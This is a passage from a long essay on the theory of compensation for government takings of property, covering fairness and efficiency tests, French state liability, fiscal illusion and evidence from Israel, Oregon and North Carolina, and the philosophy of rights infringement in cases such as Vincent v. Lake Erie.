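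It also gives partial support to the strict rule on physical invasion. Judges can easily recognise an invasion, which keeps settlement costs low. But Michelman doubted that this saving justified the rule, since governments pay for many trivial invasions while courts still need another test for serious losses that involve no invasion. The rule makes more sense if people mind intrusions on their property much more than other losses of the same size.

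### A practice that losers could accept

Michelman's second test is fairness, whatever the effect on morale. He adapted it from the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by principles that self-interested people would accept if each knew she might end up in the worst position. Under Michelman's test, a refusal to pay is fair if the person who bears the loss ought to be able to see it as part of a consistent practice that exposes people like her to less risk in the long run than any practice that would have paid her. If the government pays too readily, the cost of settling claims will stop useful projects, but if it pays too rarely, some people will suffer losses that their share of the benefits never makes up for.

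A town of 1,000 households might plan twenty traffic changes over the years. Each change saves every household $100 worth of time but costs 50 households $600 each in noise, for a net gain of $70,000. Working out who deserves payment would cost $80,000 per change, so if the town had to compensate, it would make none of them. If it doesn't compensate, and the noise moves around evenly, each household gains $2,000 and loses $600 over the years. Even a household that has just lost $600 can see that it is better off under a practice of not paying. But gains of $2,000 would never make up for losing a $300,000 house that stood in the way of one of the changes. Valuing a single house would also cost the town little, so it should pay the family that lives there.

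The two tests usually give the same answer, but Michelman described a case where they might differ. Federal officials close a wilderness area to aircraft and then to vehicles, and a man has to shut his small hunting and fishing camp because nobody can reach it. Fairness clearly requires compensation, since the loss is heavy and few others share it. Yet an administrator who cared only about total welfare might refuse, because paying could encourage many other claims over lost access, and hardly anyone would be demoralized if the public never heard about the camp.

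*Uncompensated Takings* calls this a fundamental flaw, because a theory that treats secrecy or propaganda as a substitute for payment is not really about justice. The criticism holds against the cost calculation but not against the fairness test, which depends on what the camp's owner could reasonably accept if he understood the practice. Michelman also noted that his two tests differ less if officials must assume their decisions will become public. The tests can also differ in the other direction, because the cost calculation may favour paying people who resent a loss they ought to accept as fair, even though fairness doesn't require it.

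### Protection from the majority

If a town of 10,000 taxpayers buys land worth $1 million for a park, each taxpayer pays $100 on average. If the town could take the land for nothing, almost everyone would save $100, while the owner would lose $1 million and have only one vote to oppose it. A height limit on the whole town is less dangerous because most of the people who impose it are also bound by it.

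In *The Original Understanding of the Takings Clause and the Political Process*, Treanor (1995) bases a theory of the clause on this kind of problem. He argues that the clause originally required payment for physical seizures but not for regulation, because the framers thought the political process was especially likely to fail to protect physical possession. He thinks modern courts should follow that reasoning and require payment where politics is least likely to treat owners fairly. The Supreme Court similarly suggested, in a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), that judges might need to look harder at laws directed at minorities who cannot rely on ordinary politics to protect them.

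This theory would help Messina, the diner owner in Denver, more than it would help Vicki Baker. Nobody in McKinney singled her out, and the police would presumably have fired tear gas into a councillor's house if the fugitive had run there. Michelman's fairness test supports her claim much more strongly, because her loss was rare, heavy and easy to measure.

Small groups are not always weak, either. A few landowners who each stand to lose millions may lobby harder than thousands of residents who each stand to gain $50. In *Takings, Efficiency, and Distributive Justice*, the law professor Glynn Lunney warns that a government can give up a desirable project because a few uncompensated owners oppose it. He would therefore read the clause to require paying the few in such cases. On this view, payment is useful partly because it buys off powerful owners. *Uncompensated Takings* asks why governments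 should buy off landowners when they don't pay the opponents of their other policies.

Somin is more worried about owners with little power. He argues that judges who defer to governments on public use and exclusionary zoning have greatly harmed the poor, and racial minorities in particular. He also argues that stricter review would give groups excluded from politics a way to be heard. His argument is about whether governments may act rather than how much they should pay, but it suggests that elections protect some owners much better than others.

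Restraining the majority requires the government to pay, though not necessarily to pay the owner, whereas fairness requires that the owner receive the money. In *Deterrence and Distribution in the Law of Takings*, Heller and Krier argue that courts should decide separately whether the government must pay and whether the owner must be compensated, and that there are sometimes good reasons to charge a government for a regulation without requiring it to compensate every owner.

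### Why not leave it to insurance?

Homeowners insure against fire, so perhaps they could also insure against the state taking their houses. The economists Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld laid the basis for this objection in 1984 by analysing compensation as a kind of public insurance, with taxes as the premiums. Suppose a state has 10,000 homeowners with houses worth $300,000 each, and takes ten of the houses every year. Compensation costs $3 million a year, or $300 per homeowner in tax. If the state stopped paying compensation and cut taxes by the same amount, each homeowner could spend the $300 on a private policy instead and be no worse off, ignoring insurers' expenses and profits.

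*An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (Kaplow 1986) develops the argument furthest. Kaplow regards uncertainty about government policy as similar in many respects to other uncertainty. A café owner bears the risk that a rival will open next door, and Kaplow sees little reason to treat the risk of a new road differently. Markets normally determine how much protection people buy, and he thinks they would usually handle policy changes better than government relief does. In a later model, he finds that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance creates moral hazard, because relief shields people from some of the effects of their decisions.

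Private insurers may be unable to sell insurance against takings. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Jonathan Nash conclude that private insurers could not solve the problem of pricing changes in the law, so relief has to come from government. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire from past fires, but the risk of a taking may depend on who wins the next election. *Uncompensated Takings* adds that owners and insurers would have to track officials' plans, including some that are secret. Private insurers would also spread losses over fewer people than a tax does, and they can go bankrupt.

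Even a well-run insurance market would treat some owners badly. Once the mayor of Johnston had vowed to stop the Santoro family's housing project, any sensible insurer would have charged them an enormous premium or refused to cover them. The town could then have taken the site without compensation, and the family would have borne the cost of the mayor's hostility. Kaplow could reply that high premiums usefully discourage people from building where the state will need the land. That argument works when the risk comes from the location, such as the obvious route for a railway, but not when it comes from officials' dislike of the owner's plans.

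*Uncompensated Takings* accepts that insurance would answer a complaint about equal treatment, because all owners would share the cost through their premiums. Its main objection is that the wrong person would pay. If a man takes a carton of milk from a shop without paying and the shopkeeper's insurer covers the loss, the man has still stolen the milk. Taxpayers who rent don't fit the insurance theory either, since they help pay for compensation but have no house for the state to take. It makes more sense to see them as buyers of the road. The argument is convincing when the state acquires land, but weaker for a regulation like the wetlands rule, which leaves the owner in possession.

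### Payment for people who already own property

Compensation goes to people who own property. Suppose the state condemns a block of flats worth $2 million. The landlord receives that amount, but tenants who rent by the month have to find new homes and have no constitutional claim to compensation. Some of their taxes may help pay the landlord.

The law professor Hanoch Dagan therefore proposes a progressive reading of the clause, under which compensation would depend partly on the owner's wealth and political power. He defends it against Lunney in *Just Compensation, Incentives, and Social Meanings*. Lunney agrees that compensation is important for equalising results between politically strong and weak owners, but he doubts that Dagan's scheme would work as intended. His own theory suggests it might not, because wealthy owners who expect too little compensation have the most reason to fight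 a useful project and the best means of doing so.

Refusing to pay is also a crude way to redistribute wealth. If a road goes through one of a hundred mansions, its owner loses the mansion, while the other ninety-nine owners lose nothing and get a better road. A tax could raise the same amount by taking 1% from each owner. The rich also might not lose the most from weaker protection, because Munch found evidence that owners of expensive property already got better terms.

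Still, the objection shows that the Armstrong principle is broader than the law courts have built on it. *Taking "Justice and Fairness" Seriously* argues that the principle is about distributive justice, and that the Court has never properly considered what follows from that. If the concern is who bears public burdens, it is hard to see why the landlord's building should count but not the tenants' homes. India's land law is closer to the principle in this respect because it offers help to tenants and farm labourers.

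### Do gains and losses even out?

Governments do so many things that a person who loses from one project will probably gain from others. She may live beside a noisy road but also near a new school paid for by people who will never use it. One could argue that nobody needs compensation if such gains and losses balance over a lifetime.

Michelman accepts part of this. He thinks people tolerate small uncompensated losses because they believe burdens will even out well enough to leave everyone better off. In his view, compensation is meant to keep that belief reasonable. A once-in-a-lifetime loss threatens that belief, because few people will ever receive a public benefit worth as much as their house.

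Small losses can also keep falling on the same people. In the town with twenty traffic changes, each household gained $1,400 overall because the noise moved around. If the council sends the traffic past the same 50 houses every time, perhaps because land there is cheap or few residents vote, each of those households loses $12,000 and gains only $2,000. No single change does enough damage to look like a taking, so the residents would have to show a pattern, which is hard to do in a lawsuit about one road.

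### The company that made imitation cream

French law has a remedy for heavy losses that fall on a few people, even when the state has not seized anything. A 1934 law to protect the dairy industry banned the sale of any product that resembled cream and was meant to be used as cream, unless it was made entirely from milk. A company called La Fleurette had to stop making its product Gradine, and it asked the Minister of Agriculture for compensation. After more than four months without a reply, the company treated his silence as a refusal and went to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

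The company won its case before the Conseil d'État, *Société anonyme des produits laitiers "La Fleurette"* (1938). Nobody had claimed that Gradine was dangerous to health, and the judges found no sign that parliament had meant the company to carry a burden it would not normally bear. They held that society as a whole had to bear the burden because it served the public interest. Black put it almost the same way 22 years later. The court told the minister to work out the payment, with interest, and ordered the state to pay the costs of the case.

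The decision rests on the equality of citizens before public burdens, which the French have traced to the 1789 Declaration's demand for fairly shared taxes. Notre Affaire à Tous (2020), a French environmental group, explains that the courts had long held that statutes could not make the state liable, because they expressed the general will. *La Fleurette* made the state liable for a statute without fault. The Conseil d'État did not accept until December 2019 that the state could also be liable for harm caused by an unconstitutional law.

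To succeed, a claimant has to show a loss that is both abnormal and special. An abnormal loss is more serious than the inconveniences everyone has to put up with. A special loss falls on a single person or a small group. *Responsabilité du fait des lois*, by Long, Weil and colleagues, lists special harm among the main subjects of the *La Fleurette* decision. These conditions fit Michelman's calculation rather well, because a small number of claimants keeps settlement costs down and a serious loss is more likely to demoralize people if it goes uncompensated.

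The principle covers more than statutes. *La responsabilité du fait des actes légaux* (Cossalter, Corbon and Kaltenecker, 2024) places *La Fleurette* between two other leading cases on lawful acts. In 1923 the Conseil d'État ruled on the case of Couitéas, a landowner with a court order to remove people from his land in Tunisia. The government would not send troops to enforce the order because it feared serious unrest. The court held that the government was entitled to refuse but had to compensate him if the refusal lasted too long. In 1966 it accepted that the state could also owe compensation for the effects of a treaty, but the radio company that had brought the case lost because too many others had suffered similar harm for its loss to count as special. In 2003 the court accepted that fish farmers could claim for fish eaten by cormorants, which a conservation law prevented them from shooting,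 if the losses were serious enough.

When the state bans a harmful product, the owner can be left to bear the loss. *Aucune indemnité à la charge de l'Etat du fait de l'interdiction de l'absinthe* concerns France's ban on absinthe during the First World War, for which the state owed the producers nothing. Kansas had earlier owed Mugler nothing when its ban on alcohol affected his brewery.

La Fleurette would probably have lost in the United States. *Carolene Products*, decided three months later, also involved an imitation dairy product, a mixture of skimmed milk and coconut oil. The Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on shipping it between states, and the company received no compensation. The cases differ because Congress had declared such products harmful to health, but even without that finding, an American court would have been unlikely to treat the loss of one product line as a taking.

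French protection is weaker in one important way. According to Notre Affaire à Tous, a claim under *La Fleurette* fails if the statute rules out compensation. The rule works well when parliament has overlooked a small company, but it is less useful against a majority that means to exploit one. A dairy lobby strong enough to get its rival's product banned may also be strong enough to get a clause denying payment, although France's Constitutional Council can now strike down a law that seriously breaches equality before public burdens.

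## Does having to pay restrain governments?

The two main reasons for compensation are fairness to owners and restraint of governments. A government that has to pay for property may leave it alone when the owner's loss outweighs the public's gain. Economists developed the restraint argument, and some of its sharpest critics have been economists and law professors who share their methods. Evidence from Israel, Oregon and North Carolina only partly supports it.

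### Costs outside the budget

Suppose an agency wants to flood a valley for a reservoir. The reservoir would be worth $70 million to the public after construction costs, but it would destroy farms worth $100 million, so people would be $30 million worse off in total. If the agency can take the land for free and counts only the costs in its own budget, it sees a gain of $70 million and builds the reservoir. If it has to pay the farmers $100 million, it drops the plan.

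This argument relies on fiscal illusion, the hypothesis that a government ignores costs that do not appear in its own budget. If officials already counted the farmers' losses, they would reject the reservoir even if they did not have to pay compensation. *Is the Government Fiscally Blind?* (Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky, 2015) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who suggested in 1848 that governments would spend less wastefully if all taxes were direct, because taxpayers would notice what they were paying. Blume and Rubinfeld, the economists who analysed compensation as insurance, introduced the term to the takings debate in 1984.

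A government that gets land for free could also build useful projects wastefully. Posner, whom Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky quote, argued that a government that did not have to pay for land would use it in place of other things that cost society less. A city might be able to build a clinic on two acres for $5 million, or a taller one on a single acre for $6 million, before paying for land. If land is worth $3 million an acre, the two-acre clinic costs $11 million in total and the taller one $9 million. A city that gets its land for free will choose the two-acre clinic because it is cheaper to build, and so waste $2 million.

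Requiring compensation also means that judges don't have to decide which projects are worthwhile. In *The Price of Public Action*, Stephenson (2008) argues more generally that courts can protect constitutional rights by making doubtful policies harder to enact. This can work better than direct review when officials know more than judges about what a policy will do. A court that can't tell whether the reservoir is worth $70 million or $170 million can still require the agency to pay $100 million for the farms if it goes ahead, and leave that decision to the agency.

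### Buildings that nobody should have built

Compensation can also encourage owners to waste money. Suppose a woman can spend $60,000 to build a workshop that would be worth $80,000 if the state leaves her land alone. There is a 50% chance that the state will demolish it to build a road.

| | No road | Road | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss to society from building the workshop | +$20,000 | −$60,000 | −$20,000 |
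| Gain or loss to the owner without compensation | +$20,000 | −$60,000 | −$20,000 |
| Gain or loss to the owner with full compensation | +$20,000 | +$20,000 | +$20,000 |

Without compensation, the owner faces the same risk as society and does not build. If the state promises to pay her the full $80,000, she makes $20,000 whatever happens, so she builds the workshop even though it wastes $20,000 on average. Economists call this moral hazard. The workshop would be worth building only if the chance of a road was below 25%.

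In *The Taking of Land*, Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro (1984) used a formal model to show that if the state's decision does not depend on how owners use their land, paying nothing is efficient and full compensation is not. If what owners build can affect the decision, neither rule is generally efficient. An owner who expects no payment might put up an expensive building so that the state will choose a cheaper route through her neighbour's field. But they also recognised that compensation could correct the choices of a government that counts only its own spending as a cost.

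Paying the woman only for her bare land would avoid the moral hazard. She would get the same amount whether or not she built, so she would have no reason to waste $60,000. But the same rule would be very harsh on a family whose house had stood for fifty years before anyone thought of a road. French law takes a middle course by refusing to pay for improvements that an owner made to get more compensation. It presumes this motive if the owner made them after the public inquiry into the project opened.

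Moral hazard probably affects few decisions about ordinary houses, because hardly anyone building a house expects the state to condemn it. It matters more when owners can foresee the risk. A developer near an airport might build flats knowing that planes may soon fly over them, because the state will cover the loss if they do. Miceli (2007), in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings*, disputes even the basic result. In his model, landowners themselves authorise the government to acquire land, and the compensation rule does not affect how much they invest, but real owners have much less control over what governments acquire.

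### Paying only for bad decisions

Governments may take too much property if they don't have to pay for it, but compensation may encourage owners to build too much. In *Regulatory Takings*, Miceli and Segerson (1994) try to solve both problems by making payment depend on whether the regulator or the owner acted efficiently.

Under one version of their solution, a regulator pays in full if the regulation cost more than it was worth, and otherwise pays nothing. Imagine that the woman's workshop would stand above a town's water supply. There is a 50% chance that later tests will show it would do $100,000 of damage to the water. Otherwise it will only cause a smell that the neighbours would pay $1,000 to avoid. If the tests find serious damage, the town should close the workshop and owes her nothing. She knows this in advance, so she doesn't build. If the workshop only smells, the town would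 have to pay $80,000 to get rid of a $1,000 nuisance, so it leaves the workshop open.

In the other version, compensation depends on whether the owner's decision to build was sensible given what she could have known. If it was, the town pays in full when it closes the workshop, even if closing it is right. Otherwise, she gets nothing. With a 50% chance of closure, the workshop would be worth only $40,000 on average and cost $60,000, so she would not qualify. With a 10% chance, it would be worth $72,000 on average, so she could build it knowing that the town would have to pay if it closed the workshop. This resembles the law of negligence, in which someone who takes reasonable care does not have to pay for an accident.

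The approach gives courts more guidance on the nuisance exception than Harlan did in *Mugler*. If payment depended on the owner's decision, courts would judge Mugler's claim by how likely a ban on alcohol looked when he built his brewery.

These rules would require judges to make difficult estimates, such as what clean water is worth to the town or how likely a closure looked years earlier. A mostly favourable Cato Institute review of Miceli's later book on eminent domain complained that he sometimes overestimates judges' ability to assess whether a policy is efficient. The U.S. Supreme Court raised a similar concern in *Lingle*, when it stopped using a regulation's effectiveness as a test of whether it is a taking.

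The first version also conflicts with fairness. Applied to eminent domain, it would deny payment to a family whose house was taken for a road, as long as the road was a good idea. Miceli and Segerson proposed it for regulation, where courts already refuse most claims. Even there, owners would be paid only when the government had made a mistake, whereas the Takings Clause is meant to require payment for lawful and useful acts as well.

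### Votes instead of dollars

A mayor who takes a house pays for it with taxpayers' money. In *Making Government Pay*, the law professor Daryl Levinson (2000) argues that governments respond to political incentives rather than market ones, so having to pay compensation may not affect them as it would a company. Paying too much for land reduces a company's profit, but it hurts officials only if voters or interest groups punish them for it.

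Even a government that follows the majority's wishes may go ahead with a harmful project. Suppose a state's ten districts split the $100 million bill for the reservoir equally, paying $10 million each. Six districts will get water worth $11 million each, and the other four will get water worth $1 million each. The six districts that each gain $1 million outvote the four that each lose $9 million, so the state spends $100 million on a reservoir worth $70 million.

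Levinson also noticed that the theory of fiscal illusion assumes officials weigh costs and benefits differently. The reservoir's $70 million benefit is mostly water for voters, and very little of it goes into the agency's budget. An agency that counted only its own revenue and spending would never build a free park. If officials care about benefits because voters enjoy them, they should also care about the farmers' losses, because farmers vote too.

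Compensation can even help a bad project by weakening opposition from the people most likely to object. In 1981 Detroit condemned the Poletown neighbourhood and displaced about 4,200 people to make room for a General Motors factory. The economist William Fischel emphasises that the federal government paid for most of the land. Local taxpayers therefore had little reason to object to the price.

The main reply to Levinson's objection is that politics makes some governments sensitive to money. The law professor Christopher Serkin, in *Big Differences for Small Governments* (2006), accepts much of the objection for larger governments but not for small towns. Homeowners dominate elections there and watch the value of their houses closely. They gain if a new rule makes the town more attractive, and they pay for compensation through property tax, so the council has political reasons to weigh the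 rule's benefits against its cost. But a single large award could ruin a small town, and Serkin thinks this may make officials too cautious, so that they give up rules that would have done more good than harm. Towns could reduce that danger by jointly insuring against such claims.

Money also matters to officials who want to spend it on something else. A governor who pays $100 million for farms has $100 million less for schools, and parents may punish her even if they have never heard of the farmers. This pressure is weaker when a government can borrow the money or hide a small spending increase in a large budget.

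### What property tax already does

The law professor Bethany Berger (2016) argues in *The Illusion of Fiscal Illusion in Regulatory Takings* that local governments lose money when their regulations lower land values, even if they pay no compensation, because they collect less tax from that land.

For example, a town with a 1% property tax might forbid a quarry. The owner's land falls in value by $100,000, while the houses around it rise by $130,000 in total. The town loses $1,000 a year in tax from the owner and collects $1,300 more from the neighbours, so its revenue rises by $300 a year. If the houses had risen by only $70,000, its revenue would have fallen by $300 a year. In both cases, the town would make the right decision by considering only its own budget.

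Compensation would upset this balance. The ban that raises the houses' value by $130,000 is worth having, but if the town had to pay the owner $100,000, it would need more than three hundred years of extra revenue to recover the money. A town council that looked only at its budget would allow the quarry. Berger therefore thinks requiring compensation makes towns regulate too little.

The town could avoid this problem by charging the people who gain. If it collected $100,000 from the neighbours and gave it to the owner, the neighbours would still be $30,000 better off and the owner would lose nothing. American towns already use special charges like this to pay for pavements and sewers, though it would be harder to work out how much each household gains from not having a quarry. Compensation therefore discourages good rules mainly when governments can't collect from the people who gain.

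Property tax is also a poor substitute for compensation in many cases. Many states tax farmland on its value as a farm, even if a developer would pay ten times as much for it. A town can forbid building on such land and lose no tax. Schooling the children who move into new houses may also cost a town more than it collects in tax on those houses, so it may save money by blocking homes that people badly want. The federal government, which restricts the use of private land to protect endangered species, doesn't collect property tax. Berger's argument is strongest for towns that tax land at its market price and bear few costs when people build on it.

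### Free land in Tel Aviv

Israeli law gave Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky an unusual chance to test fiscal illusion directly. Local governments there can take up to 40% of a plot without paying if the land is for roads, parks or public buildings. Until June 2001, they could also deduct that 40% from the compensation when they took a whole plot. Israel's Supreme Court then unexpectedly ruled that governments taking a whole plot must pay for all of it. The table shows the effect on a plot worth $1 million, assuming that every part is equally valuable.

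| Share of the plot taken | Payment before the ruling | Payment after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 | $0 |
| 45% | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 99% | $590,000 | $590,000 |
| 100% | $600,000 | $1,000,000 |

A government that cared only about its budget would often take exactly 40% of a plot. After 2001, it would also try to leave owners a small piece of land, because taking the last 1% of this plot would cost $410,000.

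The two law professors collected data on 3,140 takings by the city of Tel Aviv between 1990 and 2014, 97% of the total. They found no cluster around 40%. Only 3% of cases involved between 35% and 45% of the plot, and when the city took less than 40%, it usually took about a quarter or less. Nearly half of all takings covered the whole plot, and that share was significantly higher after the Supreme Court made such takings more expensive. The professors conclude, with some reservations, that officials were largely motivated by actual needs and a sense of fairness.

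This is strong evidence against the simplest version of fiscal illusion, in which officials take as much land as they can without paying. However, a city that needs 20% of a plot for a road may have no use for another 20%. The city might also have abandoned some roads if it had had to pay for them, and the study could not count roads that were never built. Officials may also have got used to taking no more than 25%, which was the legal limit until 1965. The increase in takings of whole plots after 2001 is harder to dismiss, although the city may have started projects that needed more land.

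Levine-Schnur and Parchomovsky report finding only one related study of takings. Chang, who also studied New York's settlements, examined whether officials try to keep compensation low or to serve their political interests. He found that political interests mattered more, as Levinson had predicted.

### Oregon's choice between paying and giving up

In 2004, Oregon voters approved a much broader compensation rule, Measure 37, with nearly 61% of the vote. It targeted the state's strict planning laws, which had kept most building out of the countryside since the 1970s. Its supporters campaigned with the story of Dorothy English, a 92-year-old woman who could not divide her land among her children because of the zoning rules.

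The measure applied if a land-use rule lowered the value of someone's property by any amount. The government had to either pay for the loss or waive the rule so that the owner could use the land as she could have when she bought it. Owners could not claim compensation for rules that were older than their family's ownership, that controlled nuisances, that protected health and safety, or that federal law required.

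By 12 March 2007, owners had filed 7,562 claims covering 750,898 acres. Many of the largest came from developers and timber companies rather than people like English. One fruit farmer in Hood River County demanded either $57 million or permission to build 800 houses on 210 acres. Local governments could not afford the billions of dollars owners wanted, and they waived the rules in every case but one. The exception was in the small city of Prineville, where a couple wanted $200,000 or the right to build on a scenic ridge above the town. The city had the land appraised and offered them $47,000.

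Measure 37 shows that having to pay can greatly change what governments do, whatever their officials think about money, but it doesn't show that they made better decisions. Suppose a ban on building is worth $1 million to the owners of fifty neighbouring farms and vineyards, and costs the owner of the restricted land $600,000. The county should keep the ban, but if it has no spare money and cannot charge the neighbours, it will waive it. It would also waive a ban that was worth only $10,000 to them. Since governments waived nearly everything, we can't tell from the waivers which rules were worth keeping.

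Voters soon changed their minds. In November 2007, 62% of them approved Measure 49, which cut back most of what Measure 37 had given owners. Owners with existing claims could usually build one to three houses, or up to ten if the land was not valuable for farming and they could show that their losses justified that many. Measure 49 gave them no right to build shopping centres or mines. Owners who make claims over newer rules must support their claims with appraisals of the property from one year before and one year after the rule.

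### Why the claimed losses were too high

Measure 37 did not specify how to calculate an owner's loss. Owners usually compared their land's value under the rules with its value if the government exempted them. In *How Have Land-use Regulations Affected Property Values in Oregon?* (2007), the economists William Jaeger and Andrew Plantinga explain why this comparison overstates the loss.

Suppose a hundred farmers own similar plots and nobody may build on any of them. Each plot is worth $100,000 as farmland. If the county exempted only one farmer, he could sell his plot for $400,000, because building land is scarce and the house would have fields all around it. But if the rule had never existed, all hundred farmers could have sold to builders, and competition might have brought the price down to $150,000.

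The rule has therefore cost each farmer $50,000, but each can claim $300,000. If all of them do, their claims total $30 million, six times their real loss of $5 million. Most of the $300,000 is the value of being exempt while the rule still binds everyone else.

A restriction can raise the value of the land it restricts. People may pay more for a farmhouse if they know that the hills around it will stay empty. Holmes described this reciprocity of advantage in *Mahon*. Jaeger and Plantinga examined price changes over several decades and found little sign that Oregon's rules had lowered the value of rural land in general. Some owners must have lost heavily, because averages can hide large losses on land that was about to become a suburb. But a government that paid every claim in full would have paid far too much, and the threat of such payments would have deterred it from making many useful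 rules.

### Pines cut before the woodpeckers arrive

Refusing to pay can also do harm, because owners may act early to avoid a rule. The red-cockaded woodpecker, for example, nests in old pine trees in the American South. The federal Endangered Species Act can stop landowners from cutting down trees where the birds live, and the government normally doesn't pay them for the lost timber. Owners can avoid this by cutting their pines before the trees are old enough to attract a woodpecker.

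In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael tested whether landowners destroy habitat to avoid restrictions under the Act. They compared forest plots that had many woodpeckers nearby with plots farther from the birds, using data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 plots in North Carolina. Owners close to the birds were more likely to cut their trees, and they cut them at a younger age.

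A hypothetical example shows why. A man owns pines that would sell for $70,000 today or, after allowing for interest, $100,000 in ten years. If there is a 40% chance that woodpeckers will settle there before then and make the timber worthless to him, waiting is worth only $60,000 on average, so he cuts the trees now. If the government promised to pay him $100,000 if he could not sell the timber, he would wait, and the woodpeckers might have a place to live.

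Compensation prevents waste here, rather than encouraging it as in the workshop example, because the public wants the old trees and doesn't want the workshop. The study does not show whether payment would have been the cheapest solution. Since 1995, the federal government has promised North Carolina landowners who agree to look after woodpeckers on their land that they will face no new restrictions if more birds arrive. This promise costs the government much less than buying the timber, and it removes much of the reason to cut early.

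### Charging the state without paying the owner

The amount that makes a government careful is often different from the amount that makes an owner careful or is fair to her, so Heller and Krier want courts to separate what the government pays from what the owner receives.

In the workshop example, a court could charge the state $80,000 for demolishing the building but give the owner nothing for it, because she built it knowing a road was likely. The money could go into a public fund that the road agency doesn't control. The agency would count the loss of the workshop, and the owner would have had no reason to build it.

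Separating the two payments would also help when a project harms many people slightly. In the earlier example of a town's traffic changes, working out which households deserved payment would have cost more than the noise did. The town could charge its road department an estimated $30,000 for the noise from each change and leave the households uncompensated. The department would then have a reason to choose quieter routes, and nobody would have to examine each household's claim.

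In other cases, Heller and Krier think that owners should receive compensation but the agency responsible should not pay it. For example, a state fund, rather than the police budget, could have paid Vicki Baker for the damage to her house, so that officers would not have to think about the cost during a standoff. But police who never pay for damage have less reason to avoid unnecessary damage, so the fund might charge a department that uses far more explosives than others.

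The current Takings Clause does not let a court charge the state for a taking and withhold just compensation from the owner. A legislature could create charges of this kind for losses the clause doesn't cover, such as those caused by most regulations. It would have to keep the money out of the responsible agency's budget, or the charge would not reduce what the agency has to spend. It would also need someone to bring the claims. Owners sue under present law because they keep what they win. If the money went to a public fund, they would have no reason to hire a lawyer, so the legislature would probably have to give an independent auditor the power to sue instead.

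## Does paying make it permissible to impose a loss?

Eminent domain lets a state impose a loss on an innocent owner as long as it pays. Private law sometimes lets ordinary people do the same, mostly in emergencies. In the best-known American case, a ship's crew acted sensibly in a storm, but their employer still had to pay for damage to a dock. Philosophers have used such cases to ask whether payment justifies the harm or is simply owed because of it.

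### The steamship at the dock

On 27 November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a storm blew up from the north-east. By the time the crew finished, the wind had reached fifty miles an hour. They signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it broke or wore through, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock. The dock's owners sued for $1,200, and a jury awarded them $500.

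In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the award to the dock owners, although it agreed with the shipowner that the crew had shown good judgment and prudent seamanship. The shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had thrown a disabled ship against the dock. But the crew had deliberately held the ship where it would damage the dock, saving their employer's more valuable property at the dock owners' expense. The judges compared this to taking an expensive cable lying on the dock, which everyone would expect the shipowner to pay for, however badly the crew needed it.

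Two judges dissented because they thought the damage was an accident. They pointed out that, on the majority's reasoning, the shipowner would have owed nothing if the crew had used the stronger ropes from the start. They also thought that anyone who builds a dock and contracts with ships to use it accepts the risk of storms.

The point about the ropes exposes a weakness in the majority's opinion, but it doesn't help the shipowner much, because a crew that keeps its strong ropes on during a storm is also choosing to save the ship at the dock's expense. The point about the contract is better. If a dock suffers $500 of storm damage every ten years, its owner can add $50 a year to the mooring fees, and the shipping companies will pay for the damage either way. The rule matters more when a ship ties up at a stranger's dock.

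This had happened in a Vermont case, *Ploof v. Putnam*, two years earlier. A family sailing on Lake Champlain tied their boat to a private dock during a violent storm. The dock owner's representative untied it, the storm drove it ashore, and the court held the dock owner responsible for the damage. The two cases suggest that a dock owner may not push away a ship in danger but can charge its owner for any damage it does.

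Having to pay also gives a captain a reason to choose well. Suppose staying will do $500 of damage to the dock. If leaving would cost the ship $20,000, he should stay, and he will even if his company has to pay for the damage. If leaving would cost only $100 in fuel and scraped paint, he should leave, but he may not bother if his company doesn't have to pay. Levinson's doubts about whether governments respond to costs hardly apply to a shipping company.

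### The hiker in the cabin

Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, imagines a hiker caught in an unexpected blizzard in the mountains. She breaks a window to get into a cabin boarded up for the winter and shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning his furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks she is clearly justified but owes the owner for the food, the window and the furniture.

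Feinberg explains this with a distinction from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. Someone infringes a right by doing what the right forbids, and violates it only if she also acts wrongly. The hiker infringes the owner's property right without violating it, and has to pay him for the same reason a borrower has to return what she borrowed. Feinberg argues that if the owner had no right against her, she might offer him sympathy or charity but could hardly have a duty to compensate him.

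On a rival view described by Shafer-Landau, the owner's right has exceptions, so if the hiker may enter, the right never covered emergencies like hers and she has infringed nothing. Feinberg replies that most people don't understand property this way, since they would expect the hiker to feel grateful, regret the damage and pay for it. This reply isn't conclusive, because someone could accept the exception and add a separate duty to pay for what the hiker uses, in which case she would owe the same amount on either view.

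Other critics deny that anything is owed. Christie (2006), in *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co*, argues that people owe nothing when they destroy property to save a life. He also denies that a private person may destroy someone else's property to save his own, or use it over the owner's objections. He is right that *Vincent* decided less than philosophers often suppose. The crew do not seem to have been in danger, so the case did not depend on the court's remark that a starving man who takes food should pay for it once he can. Christie also cites an English case from 1877, in which the tide drove an abandoned ship against a dock, causing more than £2,800 of damage. The House of Lords held that the shipowner was not liable without fault. But unlike the hiker, who chooses to burn the furniture, nobody in that case chose to sacrifice the dock.

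*Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism* also rejects the idea that infringing a right creates a duty to compensate. It argues, in part, that such a duty conflicts with a plausible version of luck egalitarianism, the theory that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck alone. A hiker who checked the forecast was unlucky too, so it isn't obvious that she should bear the entire loss from the blizzard. The argument seems to support a rescue fund better than it supports leaving the loss with the cabin's owner, who would then bear the hiker's bad luck.

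### The medicine in the locked box

*Some Ruminations on Rights* (Thomson 1977) describes a child who will die without a certain drug. The only supply within reach is yours, in a locked box on your back porch, and you are out of town. Thomson thinks people who break open the box and give the child the drug infringe your rights but do nothing wrong. She then changes the story so that they telephone you first and you refuse.

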